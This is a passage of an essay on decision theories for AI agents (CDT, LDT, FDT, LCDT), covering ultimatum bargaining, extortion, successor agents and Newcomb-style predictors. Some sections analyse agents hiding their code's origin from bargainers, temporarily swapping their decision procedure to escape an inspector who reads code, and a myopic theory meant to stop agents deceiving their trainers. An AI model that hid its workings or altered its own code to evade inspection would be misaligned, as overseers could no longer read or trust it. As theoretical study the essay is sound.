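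Yudkowsky (2016) argues in *Ultimatum Game* that an evidential agent also gives in. He treats the game as a simplified model of any trade in which neither side has another offer. Suppose a car is worth $5,000 to its owner and $8,000 to the only buyer in town. Any price in between benefits both, so they have $3,000 of gains to divide. If the owner is a causal agent and the buyer commits to demanding the same share of the gains as the $9.99 responder, the price is $5,003, compared with $6,500 under an even split.

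An agent that uses CDT for a limited period and negotiates over $10 with each of *n* such bargainers loses *n* × $4.99, or $4,990 for a thousand. If it sells a thousand cars and only 2% of the buyers have committed themselves in this way, it loses 20 × $1,497 = $29,940.

Ordinary people bargain differently. Yudkowsky's article includes one study's figures for how often human responders accept each offer, which give the proposer these average earnings:

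| Offer to the responder | Responders who accept | Proposer's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 20% | $1.80 |

A causal proposer who knew these figures would offer $5, simply because that earns the most. A causal responder would also do well, since 85% of human proposers offer at least $4. The agent gets into trouble when its opponents learn how it decides. (Language models are less predictable proposers. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) reports that only five of ten models offered more in the ultimatum game than in a version where the other player could not refuse.)

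### Whether another theory would get the $5

Comparing one cent with $5 assumes that a different theory would have secured the even split, which is not guaranteed. When two LDT agents play each other, each would like to be the first to commit, and Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution. He proposes an informal one. A responder who regards $5 as fair should accept a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability

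(5 / (10 − *q*))^1.01

An offer of $4 then succeeds about 83% of the time. The proposer keeps $6 if it does, so he earns just under $5 on average and has no reason to be greedy. The same formula gives him about $4.97 for an offer of one cent. The responder sometimes accepts offers below $5 because otherwise two agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would end up with nothing.

A proposer can treat greedy responders in much the same way. If a responder insists on $9, he can offer her $9 half the time and $1 otherwise, so that she averages $4.50, less than if she had settled for $5. If she insists on $9.99, meeting her demand half the time would hold her to just under $5, but he would average only half a cent, which is even less than the causal agent gets.

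Resisting helps the agent only if it affects what bargainers demand. If a bargainer would insist on $9.99 whatever the agent did, the causal agent is right to take the cent. Yudkowsky makes a similar point that a farmer should not reject a field just because its yield is unfairly small. The $4.99 is a real loss only if the bargainer would have settled for half when she expected the agent to hold out.

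*LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* uses a symmetrical version of the game to argue that no theory wins against every opponent. Each player names a whole number of dollars, and both get what they named only if the total is at most $10. Against an opponent that always names $9, a player can earn at most $1, whichever theory it follows. The post argues more generally that for any agent, someone can construct a problem and a competitor that does better in it. A committed bargainer can therefore beat an agent that follows any theory, but the causal agent differs from other agents in giving in so reliably that others have reason to commit themselves against it.

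### Yudkowsky's conditions

Yudkowsky did not think this ruled out causal agents altogether. He thought the first highly capable AI should do one limited task that would stop an AI with the wrong goals, built perhaps three months later, from destroying the world. He said its builders could "plausibly get away with" using CDT for this, provided the agent thought only about things near it in space, time and probability, was not superintelligent across all domains, and was not free to modify itself. The ban on self-modification is meant to keep the other restrictions in place.

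The agent's narrow focus protects it much as deafness protects one of Schelling's extortion victims. An agent that never considers a bargainer on another planet, or one who might exist in a century, cannot give in to her. Wei Dai has warned that an AI can weaken its position by simulating another agent for too long, because this gives the other agent a reason to commit to a deal that favours itself. A narrow agent avoids most of this risk by not running such simulations.

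But a bargainer can still approach an agent that meets the conditions. For example, a supplier could send an ultimatum to a program that buys parts for a factory, even if the program reasons only about things close at hand. Its designers would need to keep it away from negotiations or give it a rule for them. Suppose they forbid it to offer more than $5 out of every $10, before any bargainer has settled her terms. The rule loses the agent a cent against a bargainer who would never take less than $9.99, but gains it $4.99 against one who responds to the rule by settling for $5. It is worth having if more than one in 500 of these bargainers settles. A matching rule against *accepting* less than $5 would lose more money, because ordinary people often offer $4. Yudkowsky's sliding scale would therefore suit a responder better.

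Yudkowsky also thought that the designers should understand LDT even if they used CDT, because this would help them see which restrictions the agent needs. He compared them to programmers choosing how to sort a list. He would trust a programmer who understood two methods and chose the simpler one because it was easier to debug, but not one who chose it because they couldn't understand the other.

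Even so, he considered CDT unsuitable for an AI with a more ambitious job, such as working out what humanity would want on reflection and bringing it about. He thought nobody should attempt this with a first AI anyway.

### An agent that chooses its own replacement

Cohen had a less restricted agent in mind, a causal agent that was free to modify itself and existed before any other powerful AI. He asked whether it could foresee all this and replace itself with something that couldn't be exploited before a dangerous opponent arrived.

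He developed the argument in a later post. If an agent's code affects the world only through the acts it produces, a causal agent is the best one to build for any given goals. If the code has other effects, perhaps because someone reads it, the causal agent can find out about them and install whichever program does best given those effects, known as son-of-CDT. Its human builders would not need to work out the right decision theory, because the agent would do that for them. It would suffer from CDT's problems only briefly, until the replacement was ready.

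This would be a temporary use of CDT in which the causal agent decides when the period ends and what follows it. Yudkowsky objects that the causal agent will choose badly, because the bargainer's demand will also apply to the agent's successor.

Suppose an LDT bargainer accepts nothing below $9.99 from a causal agent or anything it builds. The agent can build a firm successor, which never offers more than $5, or a pliant one, which offers whatever the bargainer demands. It predicts that the firm successor would earn nothing, because the bargainer would refuse its offer, and that the pliant one would earn a cent. The agent believes that nothing it builds will change the bargainer's policy, so it builds the pliant one. But the bargainer adopted that policy because she had simulated the agent and knew it would reason this way. If the agent's reasoning had led it to build the firm successor regardless,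 she would have gained nothing by holding out for $9.99.

The agent declines to make its successor firm for the same reason it declined the patch against retro blackmail. In that case, the researcher already had a copy of its original code. The bargainer might not exist until years after the agent has replaced itself, but she can still run the same simulation if she finds a record of the original code.

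This argument works only if the bargainer looks beyond the successor to the agent that built it. If she examined and responded to the successor alone, a firm successor would get $5. The causal agent would foresee this and build one. Most of Cohen's replies concern whether a bargainer could or would consider the agent that built the successor.

### What counts as an offspring

Cohen first objected that an agent's "offspring" are not a clearly defined group. Almost anything an agent does affects which other agents later exist, and a successor need not run on the same computer as the original. His later post considers three ways a bargainer might decide which agents count as offspring.

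The hard bargainer could insist on hard terms with every agent created after the first causal agent. But some people have already followed CDT, so this would include every AI that anyone could now build, whatever its decision theory. She could instead pick out agents whose goals resemble those of an earlier causal agent. Some people who followed CDT had ordinary human goals, so this would include every AI with goals like ours. Or she could pick out agents that a causal agent created on purpose, the agents they created on purpose, and so on. Cohen thinks that some of the researchers whose work will contribute to advanced AI follow CDT, once did, or had parents who did. Under this rule, an LDT agent built with their help would be as badly off as a causal agent's successor.

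If the bargainer made any of these distinctions, choosing LDT at the start would not help. Cohen was very sceptical that competent agents would bully everyone in practice.

Yudkowsky had a different test in mind, in which a bargainer could recognise son-of-CDT by how it works, without tracing its ancestry. He said that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm that causal agents should all tend to build, and that its properties are as well defined as those of CDT. Cohen replied that son-of-CDT could be almost anything, a point that the alphabetical predictor also illustrates. If the causal agent can build a program that LDT bargainers would treat fairly, it will.

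Cohen's reply is strong against a bargainer who judges by code alone. If LDT programs deal fairly with one another, a causal agent could install an exact copy of one. To take advantage of the causal agent, the bargainer would have to refuse the copy's offer of $5 while accepting $5 from an identical program that people had written. She might have a motive, because causal agents that expected her to refuse would not install the copy. But if one installed it anyway, she would lose a deal worth $5. She would also need to know which of the two identical programs she was facing.

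Cohen adds that such a bargainer would make the problem unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's standard, since two programs that behave identically would get different results. They set unfair problems aside because a critic could otherwise object to FDT by imagining someone who hates agents that use it. If they can ignore that person, Cohen can ignore a bargainer who discriminates against son-of-CDT. This reply seems right against someone who uses the bargainer to argue that FDT is the better theory. It should reassure the builder of a causal agent less, because opponents don't have to be fair, and this one expects to make money by discriminating.

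### Hiding where a program came from

Linda Linsefors, another participant in the discussion, pointed out that the bargainer must learn the successor's history. A successor that hid this history could avoid exploitation, provided it had also made the right changes to itself. It might convince the bargainer that it had always been an LDT agent, or leave the bargainer unsure.

Leaving her unsure of a program's origin may be enough to protect a causal agent's successor. Suppose a bargainer meets many programs that offer $5, some written by people as firm bargainers and the rest descended from causal agents. Suppose also that every causal agent foresees her policy and would have built a pliant successor if it expected her to refuse $5. If *h* is the share descended from causal agents, accepting $5 earns her $5 each time, while insisting on $9.99 earns her *h* × $9.99 on average. Insisting earns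 her more only if *h* is above 50.05%. The successor therefore needs no elaborate disguise as long as she cannot tell the programs' origins apart and most of the programs it resembles are not descended from causal agents.

Wei Dai has described a tournament in which a causal agent benefits because nobody can read its code, and *Arbital's 99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* presents the case. One causal agent and 99 LDT agents play one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas without knowing each other's code. The LDT agents all cooperate, because otherwise they would defect against each other, and the causal agent defects against all of them. If a lone defector gets 3, its victim gets 0 and two cooperators get 2 each, the causal agent earns 3 per game. An LDT agent that plays everyone once averages 196/99, or about 1.98.

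Arbital answers with a story about a $20 bill in the street. Two days ago, a predictor called Omega bombed an orphanage if it predicted that the LDT algorithm's output would be to pick up the bill. An LDT agent leaves the money, and a causal agent takes it. The causal agent sees nothing unfair in this, because Omega has already gone. But the bombing depends on the LDT algorithm's output and not on the causal agent's choice, so the two agents face different problems. The same is true in the tournament, where the other 98 LDT agents will do whatever the LDT algorithm recommends. The causal agent's owner still receives the larger payoff, whether or not the tournament is a fair test of the theories.

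Secrecy is harder for an agent that has worked in public. Its developer may have documented how it was built, and customers may have kept copies of it or records of its earlier deals. A bargainer could also refuse to trust any program that won't reveal its history. An agent that hides its origin will find it harder to convince others of anything else about itself, including its promises.

If an FDT agent adopts CDT for an afternoon but arranges its return to FDT in advance, ancestry matters less, because the original FDT agent, not the causal agent, chose the restored program. A bargainer could learn nothing about how firm the restored program will be by simulating the causal agent. But if the causal agent can edit the stored copy or decide what to install in the evening, the program that takes over would be a product of the causal agent, and any bargainer who knew this could treat it accordingly.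 Yudkowsky's condition against free self-modification is therefore useful even for a very short period under CDT.

### A first AI without rivals

Cohen also argued that if the first advanced AI is powerful enough, it will gain a decisive advantage and prevent anything that could challenge it from being built, so it would meet no hard bargainers. By the standard he and Yudkowsky were using, even a more limited AI would count as a success only if it prevented dangerous rivals. Once people know how to make an AI do that, Cohen argued, they gain nothing by giving it a different decision theory. This argument does not depend on how anyone would treat a successor, but he admitted that relying on it would mean conceding a good deal of his original case.

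Like Cohen, Yudkowsky wanted the first AI to deal with the next one before it could do harm, but they disagree about what sort of agent could do this safely. Cohen's agent is unrestricted and relies on finishing the job before it has to bargain. If several developers were only months apart, it might meet an LDT rival before finishing the job, and it would have conceded far more than $10 by the time it was done. Yudkowsky's agent could meet the same rival, but it would have less to concede, because it would be doing one task and could not build successors.

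The absence of rivals on Earth also does not rule out agents that no AI could reach, which worried some commenters on Cohen's post. In a large enough universe, or in a multiverse, there may be agents that reason much as our AI does but are too far away to exchange any signal with it. An EDT or FDT agent might cooperate with them, each doing something the other values, for the same reason that it cooperates with a copy of itself in the Prisoner's Dilemma. A causal agent would not, because nothing it does can affect them. Son-of-CDT would not either, because its resemblance to the distant agents does not result from the causal agent's decision to build it. One commenter thought that most of the value people could ever create might lie in such places, so building a causal agent would be a catastrophic loss.

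Cohen replied that acts have only causal consequences. He said that changing which algorithm a brain runs does not change what any algorithm outputs, any more than it changes a fact of mathematics. He accepted that he would therefore defect against his own twin in a Prisoner's Dilemma. He would rather be someone who cooperated, but saw no way to become one "without lobotomizing" himself. The commenter answered that he didn't believe anyone could change mathematics either, but would still cooperate. He thought that asking what would follow if an algorithm had a different output was no stranger than asking what would follow from an act one won't perform.

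This is the dispute about Newcomb's problem again, with much larger and more speculative stakes. The distant agents would have to exist, be similar enough to ours, and want something that ours could provide. The risk of a temporary switch depends mostly on what the agent decides while it is using CDT. An agent that spends the afternoon ordering parts for a factory probably gives up no cooperation worth having, but if it is settling how humanity will use the resources of a galaxy, the loss could be permanent even though the agent returns to FDT that evening.

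### A causal agent that sees no point in changing itself

Yudkowsky's conditions require someone to prevent the agent from modifying itself. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* describes LCDT ("lonely CDT"), a restricted form of CDT under which the agent would have no reason to modify itself. Its designers wanted an agent that would not deceive people. Deceiving someone requires expecting to influence what that person believes or does, so they tried to build an agent that ignores its influence on others when making decisions.

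An LCDT agent starts with a causal diagram that labels every agent's decisions, including its own future ones. To choose an act, it follows each path from its present choice to another decision and cuts the last link. It fills in those other decisions using a fixed estimate of what it was likely to do, then picks the act with the best effects in the altered diagram. For example, it may know that a man would step aside if it asked him to, but when deciding whether to ask, it treats him as equally likely to step aside either way. The agent makes these cuts only when it chooses, so it can still learn how its acts affect other people.

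If this agent is offered a chance to rewrite its decision procedure, the rewrite could matter only through its later decisions. The agent treats those decisions as unaffected by what it chooses now, so it expects the rewrite to achieve nothing. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* assumes that the agent will then take the option that requires the least effort, which is to leave its decision procedure unchanged. In the comments on the post, a defender of the theory says that an agent that starts using LCDT should never stop.

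Ordinary CDT is less dependable here. In one test problem, an agent must predict what an imagined group of people consulting one another would decide, and it can first alter its own model of them. A CDT agent changes the model so that the people always decide the same thing, which makes them easy to predict, while an LCDT agent leaves the model alone. The designers also tried a weaker version of LCDT, which cuts the links only after they have passed through one other decision. It modified itself in nearly every problem that gave it the chance, so even this small relaxation removes the benefit.

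An LCDT agent would not build a successor that gives in to a hard bargainer, because it would not expect any successor to make a difference. But it would play the ultimatum game badly. As a proposer, it assumes the responder is equally likely to accept any offer, so it offers one cent. A responder who insists on $9.99 would refuse, as would most people. As a responder, it accepts one cent, since it gets the money without anyone having to make a further decision. An owner who wanted an agent that could negotiate would do better with plain CDT and a rule against offering more than half.

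The same blindness makes the agent useless for many other jobs. *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* acknowledges that it could not even ask a person to open a door for it. Its designers hope to use it to predict or imitate what others would do, which does not require it to influence anyone.

The theory also depends on which parts of the agent's diagram are labeled as decisions. If the diagram represents a person as a collection of cells, with no decision marked, the agent has no reason to cut anything and may deceive that person as readily as a CDT agent would. A commenter applies this to self-modification. The agent might accept that it cannot influence its future self, and still conclude that changing a few logic gates in a certain processor, which is in fact its own, would have excellent results.

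Another commenter suggests that the agent might delete itself to free up disk space, because it expects its future self to do the same things whether or not it has been deleted. The theory's defender accepts this and replies that LCDT does not make an agent well behaved. He argues that an agent that cannot plan to deceive its trainers will delete itself during training, where they can see the problem and correct it.

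Someone who used LCDT in an agent for a limited period would have to switch the agent back themselves. The agent would not set a timer, since the timer could matter only by changing its later decisions, and it would see no point in restoring its old theory when the work was finished. For the same reason, it would see no benefit in stopping its designers from restoring that theory, at least while their decisions and its own future ones were labelled correctly.

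## A functional agent that drops its theory for one encounter

An agent that normally follows FDT might want to use CDT temporarily because FDT occasionally recommends an act with terrible results that following CDT would avoid. Will MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) gives an extreme example called Bomb.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty and costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb, and an agent that takes it will burn slowly to death. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent to predict its choice. She put the bomb in the left-hand box if she expected the agent to take the right-hand one, and otherwise left it empty. Her forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. She left a note saying that she expected the agent to take the right-hand box. The agent is alone in the universe and will never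 face another predictor, so it has no reputation to protect.

CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live. An FDT agent takes the left-hand box, reasoning that if its procedure responds to the bomb by going left, the simulation went left too, so the box would almost certainly have been empty.

### Switching at the sight of the bomb

An FDT agent that plans to avoid the bomb by following CDT for a minute and then returning to FDT will go right and pay the $100 almost every time. The predictor simulates the agent to forecast what it would do on seeing a bomb. The simulated agent also switches to CDT and goes right, so the predictor puts the bomb in the left box.

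An agent that would go left even then almost never finds a bomb. If it values its life at V dollars, its average loss is V × 10⁻²⁴. The two policies break even when

V × 10⁻²⁴ = $100, so V = $10²⁶

For any smaller V, going left is the better policy. Suppose the agent values its life at $10 million:

| What the agent would do on seeing the bomb | Chance that the bomb is there | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
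| Go left | 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻¹⁷ |
| Go right | Almost certain | Almost $100 |
| Switch to CDT and go right | Almost certain | Almost $100 |
| Switch to CDT and go right, without the predictor foreseeing it | 1 in 10²⁴ | $10⁻²² |

The unforeseen switch is the best of these, but the agent cannot plan it, because the simulation would include any such plan. It could only come from something the predictor failed to model, such as a hardware fault. Before the forecast, the chance of an unforeseen switch is worth about $10⁻¹⁷ to an agent that would otherwise go left. Once the agent sees the bomb, the switch would save its life. Most of the argument about Bomb is over which of these two values should guide the choice.

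Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar switch in Mechanical Blackmail. They argue that an FDT agent holding the blackmailer's letter would not want to modify itself to follow CDT temporarily, because an algorithm that arranged to pay this way would attract more blackmail.

MacAskill does not specify whether the simulated agent sees a bomb. A commenter on his critique points out that FDT and CDT agree if it sees an empty box. The agent can plan to go left when the box is empty and right when there is a bomb. The simulation then goes left, so the real agent almost never finds a bomb, and if it does, it goes right, pays $100 and lives. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stating that the predictor forecasts what the agent will do when it sees the bomb, which is the only version in which the two theories disagree.

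### Is it absurd to take the bomb?

MacAskill thinks FDT's advice is more implausible than anything CDT or EDT recommends. Under his principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, an agent that is certain of its situation and of each act's outcome should choose the act with the highest payoff. An FDT agent that goes left violates this principle.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives a case with no bomb. Everyone in the world is asleep, and a predictor wakes only the people she expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later. An FDT agent that has been awake for thirty years therefore cuts off its leg, even though nothing it does now could make it more likely to have been woken.

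In his comments on MacAskill's critique, the researcher Abram Demski compares the agent in Bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds and lost. Losing does not show the bet was bad. Demski judges a policy by its average result under the probabilities that the problem specifies before the agent observes anything.

MacAskill objects that this standard would make people ignore what they learn. Someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but then found that he prefers hummus would still have to choose avocado. Demski answers that a policy can respond to any observation, so the best policy, even by the earlier probabilities, is to eat whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Bomb is unusual because the agent's response to the observation affects whether it makes the observation.

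This deals with the sandwiches, but it does not explain why an agent that knows it has lost the bet should accept the loss. Another commenter suggests that the answer depends on what the agent values. If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent cannot tell whether it is the simulation. A purely selfish agent would then go right. It would reason that if it is the simulation, its choice doesn't matter to it because it will cease to exist as soon as it chooses, and that if it is real, going left will kill it. Updateless decision theory cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which individual in them is "me". The commenter thinks people may well be selfish in this way, but sees no reason to build an AI that is. If so, it could be right to design a machine that goes left, even if going left is bad advice for a person.

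FDT's advice also depends on extraordinary trust in the story. As a third commenter notes, anyone who found himself facing the bomb would more probably have been misinformed about the predictor. Suppose the agent starts out thinking there is one chance in 10,000 that whoever arranged the boxes always includes a bomb. The policy of going left then loses an average of

$10,000,000 / 10,000 = $1,000

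FDT itself now recommends paying the $100. If a life is valued at $10 million, any doubt greater than one in 100,000 is enough to justify paying. Hardly anyone could be more certain than that about a dead stranger's methods, so a real FDT agent would almost always go right without switching theories. MacAskill's objection in principle remains, because he can stipulate that the agent has no such doubt.

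### A commitment or a game

Two replies published in July 2026 try to make the FDT agent's behaviour easier to understand. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* starts from a point both sides accept, that people should bind themselves to refuse blackmail if they can do so before the blackmailer makes her forecast. It then proposes a single promise to cover every such case, the "great commitment" to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to in advance. Someone who makes this promise acts as an FDT agent would, but he doesn't have to claim that going left is rational. He uses decision theory to judge which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" to work out how to bind his future self to some irrational ones. This is close to Parfit's view of the robbery victim, except that a promise replaces the drug.

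On this account, an agent that switches to CDT when it sees the bomb is breaking its promise. It might instead write an exception into the promise for cases of certain death. In Bomb, the exception would cost only $100, a small amount to pay to stay alive. But an extortionist who learned of the exception could threaten to kill the agent unless it paid, so the exception could cost much more in a world with other people.

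*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* assumes that nobody has predicted people accurately enough, before they make a promise, for the timing of the promise to matter. This is plausible for people, but retro blackmail shows that it can fail for a program whose original code someone else has. The proposal also concedes the word "rational" to the critics, which one commenter thought premature because there might still be a single theory of what an agent should do at all times. The author himself does not think the proposal fully succeeds, because he expects a full defence of going left to require claims about which of the agent's possible situations are real.

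The other reply treats Bomb as a game against an extortionist who can encrypt a company's files and demand $100 to restore them. Like the researcher with the computer virus, she ends up worse off if her victim refuses, so she attacks only companies she expects to pay. A company that always refuses loses its files only if she misjudges it, and few people would call its policy insane because of that one bad result.

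The comparison makes going left look more familiar, but it gives the predictor a motive she lacks in Bomb. The company is resisting someone who wants its money, while the agent in Bomb dies to uphold a policy towards a dead predictor who wanted nothing. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so anyone who finds the company sensible and the agent absurd must have some other reason, perhaps that extortion should be resisted.

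### Fair and unfair problems

In Bomb, switching theories fails because the predictor responds only to which box the agent will take. An FDT agent has a better reason to switch if somebody treats agents differently according to the theory they follow. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog (writing as omnizoid) imagines roving bands who beat up anyone who follows FDT, and a demon who pays a billion dollars to everyone who follows CDT or EDT. He uses these examples to argue that the rational person is sometimes worse off, so a theory can't be shown to be correct by the fact that its followers prosper. He doesn't take the examples to refute FDT.

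Yudkowsky and Soares accept that no theory does best everywhere, since a mind reader could give $1,000,000 only to agents that follow EDT, or only to agents that would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They claim only that FDT does best in fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how it behaves in the problem at hand. Newcomb's problem is fair, but the mind reader's offers are not, because she rewards the agent for its theory or for its behaviour in a different problem.

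This definition is hard to make precise. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine someone who has a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on the act, yet the FDT agent always loses and a causal agent might win. They think the causal agent should instead be judged by how it does in a matching game against a copy of a causal agent, but they do not know how to construct matching problems in general.

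In Schwarz's Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, the man would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. A causal agent with the same father would choose not to have children and would be happy.

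Heighn, omnizoid's opponent in the debate, calls the case unfair because it stipulates that the father followed FDT. If each father instead followed the same theory as his son, the FDT agent would exist and be miserable, while the causal agent would never have been born, because his father would have avoided the misery by not having children. FDT does better in this comparison because the man prefers a miserable life to not existing. But in a world where every father followed FDT, a causal son would have the better life.

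Schwarz also argues that each camp can define fairness to suit itself. A causal theorist can call Newcomb's problem unfair because the agent's winnings depend partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. Demski suggests a more neutral test that uses one-player games. Each game is a tree of choices and chance events, with a payoff at the end of each branch. Such a tree cannot include a rule about the player's theory, so it cannot represent an unfair problem, and the best policy is the one with the highest average payoff. This makes the claim precise, but also true almost by definition. The test also leaves out games with several players and the puzzles about logical dependence that FDT was meant to solve.

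### Does a punisher exploit FDT?

In an online discussion, one participant claimed to have found a way to exploit FDT agents. He said that he blackmailed functional decision theorists to make them look stupid. He won if they paid, and he was just as happy if they refused and suffered for it, because that made their theory look foolish.

His critics replied that he had only described someone who enjoys harming FDT agents, and that the same person could instead punish agents that use CDT, EDT or any other theory. Every agent has to decide somehow, so an opponent could always choose to punish the procedure it uses. The participant suggested that an agent could protect itself by never visibly committing to one theory. This might help against him, but an agent that nobody can read also cannot show Newcomb's predictor that it will take one box, or convince the driver in the desert that it will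 pay.

The critics seem right that this does not make FDT exploitable in the way that CDT is. The seller of boxes profits from purchases that a causal agent chooses to make, whereas the roving bands do not need the FDT agent to choose anything. The bands still matter to someone deciding which theory to install. MacAskill writes that if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would want his daughter to follow anything else. How much weight this should carry depends on whether such people exist.

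### Threats made by changing one's own values

The participant also suggested that a blackmailer could make her threats believable by changing her values so that she would enjoy harming FDT agents. Her victim may doubt her if she would lose by carrying out a threat, and this change would remove his reason for doubt.

An FDT agent refuses to pay someone who changed herself to get the payment, because paying would give others a reason to do the same. But if someone has always had unusual values, the agent may treat paying her as an ordinary trade. For example, it might pay someone who loves turning metal into paperclips to leave its metal alone.

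The agent may be unable to tell a naturally spiteful person from an opportunist who has changed their values to make money. Suppose one spiteful person and 50 opportunists could each threaten $1,000 of damage unless the agent pays $100. The opportunists will change their values only if they expect to profit. If the agent's policy is to pay, all 51 make the threat and the agent loses $5,100. If its policy is to refuse, only the spiteful person carries out the threat and the agent loses $1,000. Refusing is better as long as there are more than nine opportunists for each spiteful person.

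The participant answered that a blackmailer could change her values even if the agent didn't pay. In this calculation, such a blackmailer counts the same as a naturally spiteful person, and if there were enough of them, paying would be the better policy. An FDT agent that temporarily switched to CDT would pay everyone who had already changed their values, even if its payments encouraged more people to do so.

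### Changing the choice or changing the code

An FDT agent that faces a punisher needs to know what the punisher checks. One of omnizoid's commenters asked how the demon with the billion dollars would find out which theory an agent follows. If the demon simulates how the agent would behave in Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent that knows about him can take both boxes and still be following FDT, because a billion dollars is more than a million. But if he reads the agent's mind, taking both boxes doesn't help, and the agent has to change how it decides.

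omnizoid replied that the demon is omniscient and that, by stipulation, the agent cannot change its theory. He found this realistic, since he could not choose to start believing in FDT himself. A program is less limited, because it may be able to replace its own code.

| What the punisher checks | What the agent must change |
|---|---|
| What it does | Its choice only |
| The code that is making its decisions when she looks | Its decision procedure, until she has finished |
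| All its code, including any timer that restores FDT | Its decision procedure, with nothing in the code to restore FDT |
| Whether it has ever used FDT | Nothing will help |

Even a punisher who reads code has to decide what counts as FDT. One example from the online discussion is a program that contains both theories but always calls the FDT part. Another program might keep its old procedure but take the actions FDT prescribes. A punisher could spare both programs or punish both, and the agent would have to find out which.

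If the inspector checks only the code in use, FDT can recommend a temporary switch to CDT. The agent asks what would follow if its procedure chose to install CDT before the inspection, and finds that it would escape punishment. This is consistent with Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT agents have no reason to abandon their theory, because the claim covers only fair problems.

The switch is worthwhile when

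expected punishment avoided > gains from predictors lost + cost of the change

Suppose an inspector fines any agent that is running FDT $1,000,000. There is a 90% chance that she will inspect this agent and an 80% chance that the switch will satisfy her if she does. The switch then saves an average of

0.9 × 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $720,000

Suppose also that on each day under CDT the agent loses $250 to sellers of boxes and has a 1% chance of facing Newcomb's predictor without warning, which costs it an average of $9,790 a day. Switching to CDT and back costs another $20,000, including an allowance for the risk that the switch back fails.

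If the agent knows which day the punisher will inspect it, it can switch to CDT for that day alone and gain $689,960 compared with keeping FDT. If it knows only that she will come sometime in the next 100 days, and has to use CDT throughout, it loses $1,004,000 to predictors and sellers and ends up $304,000 worse off than if it had kept FDT. At these amounts, the switch stops being worthwhile after about 70 days. A punisher can therefore make a temporary switch too expensive by keeping her schedule secret, even if the fine stays the same.

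### CDT by default

A version called pragmatic FDT, also proposed in July 2026, has the agent first work out what CDT recommends. The agent then looks for processes elsewhere that match its own decision-making, such as a copy of itself or a predictor's simulation. For each possible match, it finds the policy that would do best if the other process followed the same policy, allowing for the chance that the two don't really match. If the best of these policies beats CDT's choice, the agent adopts it. Otherwise, as in ordinary choices, it follows CDT.

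In Newcomb's problem, suppose the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that the predictor's simulation matches the agent's procedure, and that the opaque box is empty if it doesn't match. Taking one box is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both, as CDT recommends, is worth $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box if *q* is above 0.1%.

The proposal was partly an answer to MacAskill's complaint that nobody can say when two machines are running the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and shows none wherever an ordinary one shows a minus sign. The two run the same algorithm if the sign means "positive" abroad, and different algorithms if it means "negative". MacAskill argues that only interpretation could settle which, and that FDT's advice is therefore indeterminate. A pragmatic agent doesn't need to settle it, because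 it can work out what one calculator will show from what the other shows by adding or removing the minus sign.

The agent checks for matches much as an engineer would. An exact copy needs little checking, and so does the same code on another machine, unless a hardware fault or a difference in timing interferes. Two programs with different code may still give the same answers to the questions that matter, and the agent can test this by searching for an input on which they differ. If someone claims to be a good predictor, the agent can ask for randomised trials, which would show whether she is tracking how people decide or only something correlated with it.

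MacAskill gives an example of the second kind, a predictor that knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. An FDT agent would probably treat this as a mere correlation and take both boxes. He thinks most real predictors would be more like this one than like a simulator. He also objects that if the predictor improved in tiny steps, FDT's recommendation would have to change suddenly at some arbitrary point.

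Pragmatic FDT's advice still changes suddenly from one kind of predictor to another. An agent's choice can't change its nationality, so the agent takes both boxes against a predictor who knows only its nationality. It usually does the same against a person with good intuition, who can't read it well enough to reward a plan to take one box. Against a simulator, it takes one box. If it becomes clever enough to tell whether it is inside the simulation, it takes one box there and both boxes in reality. These changes are less arbitrary than MacAskill suggests, because each comes at a point where a different policy starts to earn more.

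In Bomb, a pragmatic agent that values its life at $10 million would go left only if it had been more than 99.999% sure that the predictor's simulation matched its own procedure. Randomised trials could hardly justify that confidence, because a predictor with an error rate of one in 100,000 would still pass 100,000 trials without a mistake more than a third of the time.

Defaulting to CDT is convenient when no predictor is present, because the two theories then agree, but it lets others exploit the agent whenever it overlooks a real match. The agent will then buy the seller's boxes and pay the blackmailer, as any causal agent would. Finding matches can be arbitrarily difficult, and an opponent has good reason to hide how she makes her forecasts. Someone who rewarded the agent for choosing its second-best policy would also defeat it.

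A friendly predictor, such as the driver in the desert, faces a related problem. She can rely on an ordinary FDT agent to pay if she knows that it follows FDT and understands its situation. With a pragmatic agent, she also has to be confident that it will recognise the link between its decision and her forecast, because if it misses the link it will keep the $1,000 when they reach town.

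## Programs and language models that must make their commitments believable

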